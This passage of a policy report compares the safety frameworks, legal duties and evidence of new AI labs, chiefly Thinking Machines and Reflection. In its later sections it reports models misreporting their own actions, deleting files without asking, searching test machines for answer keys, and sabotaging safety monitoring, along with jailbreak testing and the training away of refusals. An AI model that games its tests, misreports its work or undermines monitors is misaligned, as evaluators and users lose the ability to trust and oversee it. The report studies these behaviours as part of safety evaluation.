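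Reflection had also promised to release a technical report with Beam's safety results alongside the weights, and to make its in-house safety tests public, according to Help Net Security. The weights came out on 16 October. The report that Broadband Breakfast describes, which covers tests involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, is dated 5 November, 20 days later, though Reflection may have published some safety results sooner. Reflection released some measuring tools with the weights, and these may include the in-house tests, but it is unconfirmed whether those tests are public.

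In the November report, Reflection rated Beam's added risk as "limited" in each of four categories. It also acknowledged that users can change or remove the model's safeguards.

Reflection has been more cautious with Laser, a separate tool that tests cybersecurity defences. So far only vetted organizations can use it. This is the best sign yet that the company will restrict something it considers dangerous, although companies also often launch commercial products with limited early access.

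The table below compares the two labs' commitments part by part.

| Part of a commitment | Thinking Machines | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and everyday misuse | Four categories, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Tests | Internal tests, four outside organizations, and versions retrained to comply with harmful requests | Internal tests and outside evaluators |
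| Result that triggers action | "Material" added risk, with no figure | Severe risks that are irreversible after release; no figure reported |
| Action | Keep the model at a more restricted stage | Withhold the model |
| Who decides | Not named | Not reported |

Both new labs are most specific about dangers and tests, and vaguest about what would trigger action and who would decide. Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps at established labs, where it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The new labs' policies are less detailed than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but not obviously different in kind.

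### Labs without a public model need a framework too

It is unclear whether SSI, AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop have written safety frameworks. The SaferAI study and the Future of Life Institute's index don't cover them. The labs' public statements of purpose can't substitute for a framework, because they don't specify what result would make a lab stop.

Even a lab that has released nothing may need a safety framework, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause harm while the lab's own staff were using it. Frameworks can therefore include security measures and tests during development. The reviewers for the index considered established labs weak in this area too. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that some outside testing finished only after employees had been using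 the model widely for a while.

This gap would matter most at SSI if it kept to its plan of releasing nothing before superintelligence. SSI would then make all its most dangerous decisions before the first release, when outsiders would have no model to test. Outsiders would learn more from a published list of the results that would make SSI stop training than from its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

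### The marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines and Reflection both justify their releases largely with a marginal-risk argument, that a release is acceptable if it adds little to the danger from models people can already get. In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines concludes that the model poses no risk of "material uplift" beyond what other open-weight models already offer. It describes Inkling's remaining weaknesses, such as sometimes complying with harmful requests presented as role-play, as typical of any open-weight model. Established labs use this argument too. Meta, for example, has released a coding model's weights on similar grounds.

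Let S be the set of models that anyone can download, and let R(S) be the total danger they pose. A new model m adds

Δ = R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S)

The lab releases its model if it adds little risk beyond that of the models already released. The new model then joins that set, so the next lab compares its own model with a more dangerous set.

The invented sequence below shows how this can go wrong. At the start, the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous abilities, and every lab treats an increase of 3 points or less as immaterial. The last column shows what would happen if the labs instead agreed never to release a model that scores above 50.

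| Release | Best open model before | New model | Increase | Allowed by comparison? | Allowed by a fixed limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 43 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lab B | 43 | 46 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lab C | 46 | 49 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lab D | 49 | 52 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Lab E | 52 | 55 | 3 | Yes | No |

Every lab can truthfully report that it added little, but the best open model's score has risen by 15 points to 55, and no lab had to ask whether 55 was too dangerous. If each release may raise the score by ε, n releases can raise it by nε, and the rule doesn't limit n. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let a whole industry's standards weaken in this way.

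The real baseline is rising quickly. Thinking Machines reported that Kimi K2.5, an open model from early 2026, scored 51.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work. By October another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had reached 90.6 per cent. Different organizations measured the two scores, and the test doesn't measure danger, but command-line skills are useful for hacking as well as for ordinary work.

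Comparing average scores can also hide an increase in danger. Suppose existing open models solve 60 per cent of the problems an attacker faces, and a new model also solves 60 per cent. If they solve the same problems, the attacker gains nothing from having both. If their successes are independent, together they solve 84 per cent, because both fail on only 16 per cent. A table of averages would show no added danger in either case.

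The marginal-risk argument, that a new model adds little risk beyond existing ones, gets weaker the more the new model's knowledge differs from theirs. This is a problem for a lab that wants to be different. A model with different knowledge would be more useful for checking other models, but it could also help an attacker with problems the others can't solve.

Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Even in its compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most individuals have. Inkling 2 Mini needs only about 20 gigabytes. A model can therefore be weaker than the best open models and still give many more people access to a harmful ability. A fair comparison would be between Mini and other models that run on a laptop.

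The most direct way to measure added risk is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The index found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial for the flagship model the index assessed. A lab that relies on automated tests has to estimate how much the model would help a real person, so a finding of "no material uplift" is less certain than it sounds.

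### Why comparison with existing models is still a reasonable test

Withholding a model achieves little when people can already download clearly stronger ones, because someone planning an attack would use one of those instead. The public would also lose the benefits of another open model, including safety research that depends on access to weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how easily users can remove a model's refusals partly by studying open models.

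The comparison also suits Inkling better than the sequence from Lab A to Lab E suggests, because each of those labs released the most dangerous open model so far, while Inkling was well behind the best open models on many tests. Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to FutureSearch. General ability isn't the same as danger, but these results make it more believable that the two releases added little risk, and most of the responsibility for a rising baseline lies with the developers that raise it.

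A fixed limit also has problems. Nobody knows which test score corresponds to an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, and a limit set too low would block useful models for no benefit. If only one lab followed the limit, attackers could still download models from the others. A small lab can at least make a comparison now.

Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't extend dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. They may do so soon. Its Inkling 2 Small scored 25.4 per cent on FrontierCode, a programming test, against 28.5 for an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17.3 for Kimi K3. Reflection wants its open models to become the default choice. If it succeeds, it too will no longer be able to argue that its models don't extend dangerous capabilities.

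Either lab could keep the comparison and also set a limit that doesn't move when competitors release stronger models. It could, for example, compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, or with what a person could do using only a search engine. The stop conditions Thinking Machines has promised would be an obvious place for this limit, provided the company publishes it before testing the model it applies to.

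## Which laws apply to a new lab

Thinking Machines and Reflection probably wrote their safety policies by choice. American laws that require a safety framework apply only to large developers. California and New York identify these by revenue and by the computing power used to train a model, while the European Union uses computing power alone.

Computing power here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The laws write it as a power of ten, so 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. They use it as a rough stand-in for danger because legislators can't say in advance which models will be able to help someone build a weapon. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

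### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner.

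| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Usually every three months |
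| Protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Penalty under the transparency rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts are the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of these facts concerns the model's dangers, and Inkling's model card already gives most of them.

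SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and it can loosen the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't require them to be strong. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million while drafting the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

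The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This limits the marginal-risk argument, because a covered lab could discount dangerous information found in a library but not information available only from other AI models.

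SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish its report by the time it releases the weights. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment changed the test for a large developer from computing power to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

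New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the same thresholds as California's law and, like it, does not exempt open weights. New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also register with a state office, help fund it and, if privately held, name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent. The office can add reporting rules. These requirements would matter to Reflection, which is based in Brooklyn, if it grew large enough.

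### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also prepare technical documentation, unless they release the model with public weights under a free and open licence.

The waiver ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite passing the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,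 whichever is higher.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would mainly delay rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, but it is unconfirmed whether later revisions did.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, when neither had released a model. Whether either has signed since is unconfirmed.

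### How much computing power Inkling and Beam used

A common estimate of the operations used in pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Inkling, the formula gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

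and for Beam

6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The formula is approximate and leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It is less reliable for Inkling because the 45 trillion tokens include images, audio and video, which need extra processing and may not all count in the same way.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate, and it matters most for Beam. The four-week run on 10,500 GB300 chips that Mynavi News reported comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. For the run to reach 10²⁶ operations, each chip would have needed to do about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Subtracting Beam's pretraining compute from the 10²⁶ total lowers that rate only to 3.8 × 10¹⁵.

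According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. Beam would therefore have needed more than the 16-bit peak, or about three quarters of the 8-bit peak, for four weeks without a break. Large training runs often achieve less than half of the peak, and reinforcement learning usually does worse because the chips spend much of their time generating text one token at a time. The chips are faster in 4-bit arithmetic, but they would still have had to run at an unusually high rate.

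Beam's training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the number of attempts is further evidence of this. Reaching 10²⁶ over 100 million attempts would take 10¹⁸ operations per attempt. Writing a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter, so the average attempt would have been more than 5 million tokens long. Beam can work with at most about a million tokens at once.

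### What the estimates mean for the two labs

| Law | Compute threshold | Inkling | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below, by a factor of about nine | Almost certainly below |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Below, by a factor of about nine | Almost certainly below |
| EU systemic-risk rules | 10²⁵ | Probably just above | Uncertain |

Unless either lab has privately trained a much larger model, neither is a frontier developer under the American laws, so these laws do not require a safety framework, model report or incident report from them.

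In Europe, Inkling is probably just over the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If either number in the formula were 10 per cent lower, its pretraining compute would be slightly below the threshold, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which raise the total. Thinking Machines has published the EU's training-data summary for Inkling, so it evidently accepts that the Act's basic duties apply. It is unconfirmed whether the company has notified the Commission that Inkling passed the systemic-risk threshold.

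Beam's pretraining used a third of the EU's compute threshold, but its reinforcement learning could have supplied the rest. Each chip would have needed to average about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly a tenth of its 16-bit peak, which is quite plausible. But this would mean about 365,000 tokens per attempt, which is long even for an agent. A lab that knows only its pretraining total could therefore misjudge its legal position.

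Both labs may soon pass the American compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Thinking Machines expects at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027. If that powers about 500,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second (both rough assumptions), the lab could reach the threshold in a little over two days. Reflection has already started training Beam's successor.

After that, most of the labs' duties would depend on their revenue. FutureSearch forecasts annualized revenue of $60 million for Reflection at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. Even the top of that range is below $500 million. FutureSearch cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy it. If Nvidia took control, its revenue would count too, which would immediately put Reflection above $500 million. The minority stakes Nvidia already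 holds in several new labs shouldn't have this effect, because the law combines the revenue only of companies linked by control.

SSI is the clearest example of the gap. Because it has no product to bring in revenue, it could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a framework. It would have to publish the basic report only when it deployed the model. It would have to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but SB 53's civil penalties would not apply if it failed to report an incident.

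### Training-data disclosure applies without a size threshold

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post high-level summaries of the data used to train any generative AI system made available since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin (2026). The requirement applies to all developers, including a startup releasing its first model and established labs such as OpenAI.

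The nine headings in Thinking Machines Lab's data document closely follow the subjects covered by California's law, although the document doesn't mention the law. The law requires a "high-level summary", which allows answers as vague as the company's. Reflection's detailed account of Beam's data probably goes well beyond that requirement.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their right to free speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest and warns that the case could preview constitutional arguments against other AI rules. xAI does provide a summary in Europe. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated that August, covers a fine-tuned successor, Grok 4.6.

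### Did xAI break SB 53 with Grok 4.5?

xAI, then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California law by publishing no transparency report with the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* found no safety information alongside the launch either, and called the case a test of whether the law "has any teeth".

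SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. It reports tests of cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and resistance to jailbreaks. In the jailbreak tests, Grok complied with 0.73 per cent of the requests it should have refused. SB 53 requires developers to publish this kind of report before or when they deploy a model, so a later card would not make the original release lawful if the law covered Grok 4.5. The card's contents page has no heading for loss of control, one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk.

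The company doesn't appear to have answered the allegation directly. Its strongest defence would be that Grok 4.5 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but the card's section on training gives no total. A defence based on low revenue is unlikely to work, because SpaceX owns the company and SpaceX's revenue counts too. It is unclear whether California's attorney general, the only official who can seek the penalty, has investigated.

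In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra precautions its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and believed it had complied with the law. They disagreed partly over whether the model was autonomous enough to need the precautions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, according to Fortune.

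Both complaints were possible because the law gave outsiders a deadline to check xAI against and a published framework to check OpenAI against. If Reflection ignored its own framework while it was too small for SB 53 to apply, outsiders could still criticize it, but they couldn't say it had broken this law.

### Federal review before release

The federal government has a separate system for reviewing leading models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so it could assess the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security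 Agency were expected to help set and monitor the standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

A White House official said that OpenAI hadn't received a "green light" because "no such permission is required or granted". Transformer points out that this contradicts OpenAI's own statements. A new lab with a very capable model might therefore face a delay that no published law describes.

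American open-weight models may be exempt from pre-release security reviews. FutureSearch reports that the White House finalized the exemption in August 2026, but no official source has confirmed this. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. If the FutureSearch report is right, Thinking Machines and Reflection could publish weights without a review that OpenAI faces for a closed model.

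The marginal-risk argument favours such an exemption, because strong Chinese open models would remain available without it. The argument against it is that a lab can't recall published weights. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that users can undo some attempts to remove harmful knowledge by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, at least when the model is more dangerous than those already available.

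### Do the thresholds spare the right companies?

California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A lab with a few dozen staff has few people to write compliance reports, and a mistake could be expensive even if its model were harmless. Clear numerical thresholds also let founders work out their legal duties before they start training, which would be difficult if the law depended on a test of dangerous abilities.

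But computing power is becoming a weaker guide to ability. Inkling 2 Mini roughly matched the much larger Beam on a programming test. A model's design also affects how much computing power its training takes. If all of Inkling's 975 billion parameters had been used for every token, the same pretraining would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the American threshold. And SB 53's definition doesn't mention the computing power behind another lab's model, so a developer that trains its model on a strong model's outputs can reach the same ability with a smaller total.

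The revenue test is harder to defend. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and costs an illustrative $3 per hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $83 million. A company with that much to spend can afford to write a safety framework, especially as METR offers a template. Revenue depends on having customers, so it is a poor guide to whether a company's unreleased model is dangerous. Requiring a framework from every company above the compute threshold, with lighter paperwork for small companies, would exempt almost every startup and still cover SSI if it trained a very large model.

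The Frontier Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would sort developers into three tiers. All would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, and larger ones would also need a framework and an annual independent audit, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

California may move sooner. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. It gives the state's Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

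## How a new lab's safety claims can be checked

American law does not yet require Thinking Machines or Reflection to show anyone how they test their models, so outsiders rely on what the two companies publish and whom they give access to. The value of a safety claim therefore depends largely on whether the lab could have hidden a bad result.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table starts with the weakest kind of evidence and ends with the strongest.

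| Evidence | What outsiders learn | How a problem could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | What the lab hopes to do | There are no results to check |
| The lab's own tests | What the lab found, using methods it chose | The lab can leave a test out of its report |
| Unnamed outside testers | That someone else took part | Nobody can ask the testers whether the lab's summary is fair |
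| Named testers with published results | Who tested what, and what they found | The lab may have set the scope and approved the text |
| Testers free to publish without approval | What the testers themselves consider important | The lab can limit what they see |
| Weights that anyone can examine | Anything a researcher can find in the finished model | Nobody may look, or the problem may lie outside the model |

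Testers' freedom to publish matters even if all testers are equally good. In the earlier hypothetical test, an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and one pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.75. Suppose a lab hires three testers whose mistakes are independent, then publishes only one favourable report. The chance that at least one of the three passes an unsafe model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, and at least one will almost always pass a safe model. The published pass therefore multiplies the odds by only about 2. If all three testers had to publish, three passes would multiply the odds by about 107.

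A lab's own test results are more convincing when they are unflattering, because a lab has little reason to invent a fault. For example, users can believe Thinking Machines' warning, reported in kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*, that Inkling 2 Mini may delete or overwrite files without asking and may misreport what it has done.

The order reflects how hard it is to hide a problem, so a lab can rank high without having done much safety work. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025, which let outsiders examine it, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders couldn't tell.

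### Where each lab stands

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside assessors work inside their companies, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports the company's own tests of whether a new model would sabotage safety monitoring. Gray Swan, which controls its own findings, has also tested Google's models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour in a coding model whose weights Meta then released.

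| Lab | Strongest evidence available | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | Statement of intent | Its website |
| AMI Labs | Statement of intent | Public statements by LeCun and LeBrun |
| Ineffable | Statement of intent | Silver's public statements |
| Discovery Loop | Statement of intent | Dean's public statements |
| Thinking Machines | Public weights; named testers, with results only in summary | Inkling's model card and *A Safe Path to Open Weights* |
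| Reflection | Public weights; named testers; its own tests with detailed results | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Anthropic | Assessors who can publish without its approval | *An update on independent evaluators* |
| OpenAI | Assessors who publish independently | *Our first phase of embedded assessments* |
| Google DeepMind | Tests by Gray Swan, which controls its own findings | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
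| Meta | Public weights for some models | Muse Spark Open and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

Safety claims by Thinking Machines and Reflection are easier to check than the labs' age might suggest, because anyone can examine their models Inkling and Beam directly. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. But an assessor inside Anthropic can find out how the company trains a model and uses it before release, which can't be learned from public weights. The strongest evidence would come from combining public weights with inside access.

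### Biological risk, line by line

Thinking Machines Lab's model card for Inkling covers all of the lab's safety testing in a few hundred words, while Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* devotes about 40 pages to safety. Their accounts of biological risk show how much this difference matters.

| Item | Inkling's model card | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Internal tests of knowledge and procedures, not named | Seven named tests |
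| Size | Not given | Between 10 and 542 questions or tasks per test |
| Results | No scores | Scores compared with 12 other open models |
| Comparison with people | None | Experts' scores on four tests |
| Version with refusals trained away | Tested, but no scores | None described in the biology section |
| Outside testing | Mentioned, but the tester isn't named | Mentioned, with a separate section on outside testers |
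| Trial with human users | None described | 20 novices |
| Conclusion | No "material uplift" beyond other open-weight models | "Limited" added risk |

Outsiders can use Reflection's figures to dispute its conclusion. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses that could be used as weapons. For each question, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so random guessing would rarely succeed. Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of the 13 models and almost twice the expert benchmark of 31 per cent. On a separate virology test, it tied for third with 52 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts.

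Reflection still rated Beam's added risk as limited, because other open models provide nearly as much knowledge. Four of them scored within about a point of Beam on the pathogen test, a gap of roughly one question. A critic could reply that Beam's rank matters less than the fact that all 13 models outscored the experts. Reflection could answer that written questions don't measure laboratory skill. Inkling's card contains no figures that would let readers debate its risk this way.

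Reflection's scores may also understate the danger. Three of the tests, including the one on pathogens, count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a version of Beam without refusals might score higher. In another test, models had to disguise dangerous DNA sequences from the screening that DNA suppliers use. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent and ranked eleventh, but it ranked fifth with 51.6 per cent when only the best of its three attempts counted. A real attacker could also try several times, though they might not know which attempt was best.

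Thinking Machines' testing was better than Reflection's in one way, because it also tested Inkling after training away the model's refusals, as a determined attacker would. If it published those scores, its evidence on this point would be stronger than Reflection's.

Established labs usually publish far more than Thinking Machines did. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, with 36 pages on the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A separate 25-page report covered safeguards. Only two of the 122 pages covered outside evaluations, so the card's length mostly reflected how much Anthropic said about its own tests. A later edition from the institute describes a large developer's card that explains its hacking tests in detail, including the computer setup, the types of challenge and an assessment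 by the outside firm Pattern Labs.

xAI, founded in 2023, gives methods and results for tests involving weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A young company can therefore publish this kind of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that doing so provides evidence for a lab's safety claims and lets others examine the test itself. A flawed test could then be corrected before other labs copied it.

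Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Inkling's card combines these two judgments. The rating without safeguards matters more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Reflection's trial with 20 novices

Reflection also ran a small human uplift trial, a kind of test that the Future of Life Institute had found missing for nine companies' flagship models. An outside firm recruited 20 people without a scientific education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each spent five hours writing a laboratory plan to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, with only the model for help. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

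Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Without that user, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

The trial can't show that neither model offers novices material help, as Reflection concluded. Every group used an AI model, so the trial compared Beam with Kimi but didn't measure what either adds to an ordinary web search. It could also easily have missed a rare success. If Beam enabled one novice in 20 to write a workable plan, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that nobody in a group of ten would succeed because of it.

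Reflection acknowledges that the trial's sample was small and the result wasn't statistically significant. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Publishing a weak trial and disclosing its flaws is still more useful than asserting that a model poses no material risk, because other researchers can see how to improve the trial.

### What Reflection found when it tested Inkling

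Some of the most detailed outside evidence about Inkling comes from a competitor, Reflection. It compared Beam with 12 models, including Inkling, and published the kind of scores that Thinking Machines had left out.

Inkling scored 55.5 per cent on the virology test, second among the 13 models. It also succeeded in every attempt to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, a skill with both legitimate and dangerous uses. These results are consistent with Thinking Machines' claim that Inkling adds little to what other open models can do, since GLM-5.2 did slightly better on the virology test and equally well on the design task.

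Inkling's refusals look much weaker than the near-perfect StrongREJECT score in its own model card suggests. Reflection tested models on BioTIER, a set of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 64.6 per cent and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1 per cent. The highest score outside the top three was 35.9 per cent, so Inkling refused at most that share. Both results can be right because the two tests cover different requests, but BioTIER deserves more weight when judging biological weapons risk.

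Reflection also read records of how the models behaved during the DNA design task. Inkling and Beam searched the test computer most actively for files about the grading, such as hidden instructions or expected answers. They found nothing that could help, and the searches may have been ordinary exploration. The behaviour still matters because a model that found an answer key could pass a safety test without having the ability or habit the test was meant to measure.

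Reflection has a reason to publish these comparisons, because evidence of dangerous knowledge in other open models makes it easier to argue that Beam adds little risk. But Reflection also reported that Beam came first on the pathogen test, and anyone with enough computing power can use Inkling's public weights to check the figures.

### What the invited testers found

Thinking Machines summarizes what Inkling's four outside testers, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, found in a single sentence. The company says they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models and, "where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards. Readers can't tell which tester reached which conclusion, or how close any of them came to a different one.

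According to Reflection's report, Gray Swan tested for jailbreaks, hidden instructions and cheating, and the security firm Irregular tested for cyberattacks. Each test has its own section, so readers can at least tell who examined what. It is unconfirmed whether the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or METR has tested Inkling or Beam.

It is unconfirmed who tested Inkling 2 Small before the planned release of its weights, or what they found. According to kv.by, Hugging Face checked that the research version of Inkling 2 Mini worked but did not evaluate it in detail, so the lab's reassuring sabotage results for that version still need an independent check.

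### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter a lot if OpenAI released the model in the meantime. The agreed scope could also stop an assessor from investigating a suspicion that falls outside it.

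METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. On 5 November, after examining internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. A tester that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might not have released these findings.

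In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing everything could make the race between developers worse. But without much of the evidence, readers can't check METR's estimate themselves and have to trust its judgment. They are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's word.

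Both arrangements are very recent, and there is no record yet of what happens under either when an assessor objects to a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which predates both, credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. The two companies are ahead of most new labs on outside scrutiny, even though they have loosened their promises to pause.

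### What public weights add and what they cost

With a closed model, most outsiders can only send requests and read the answers. Public weights let researchers repeat a lab's test under the same conditions, retrain the model to see what it can do without refusals, and study its internal workings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

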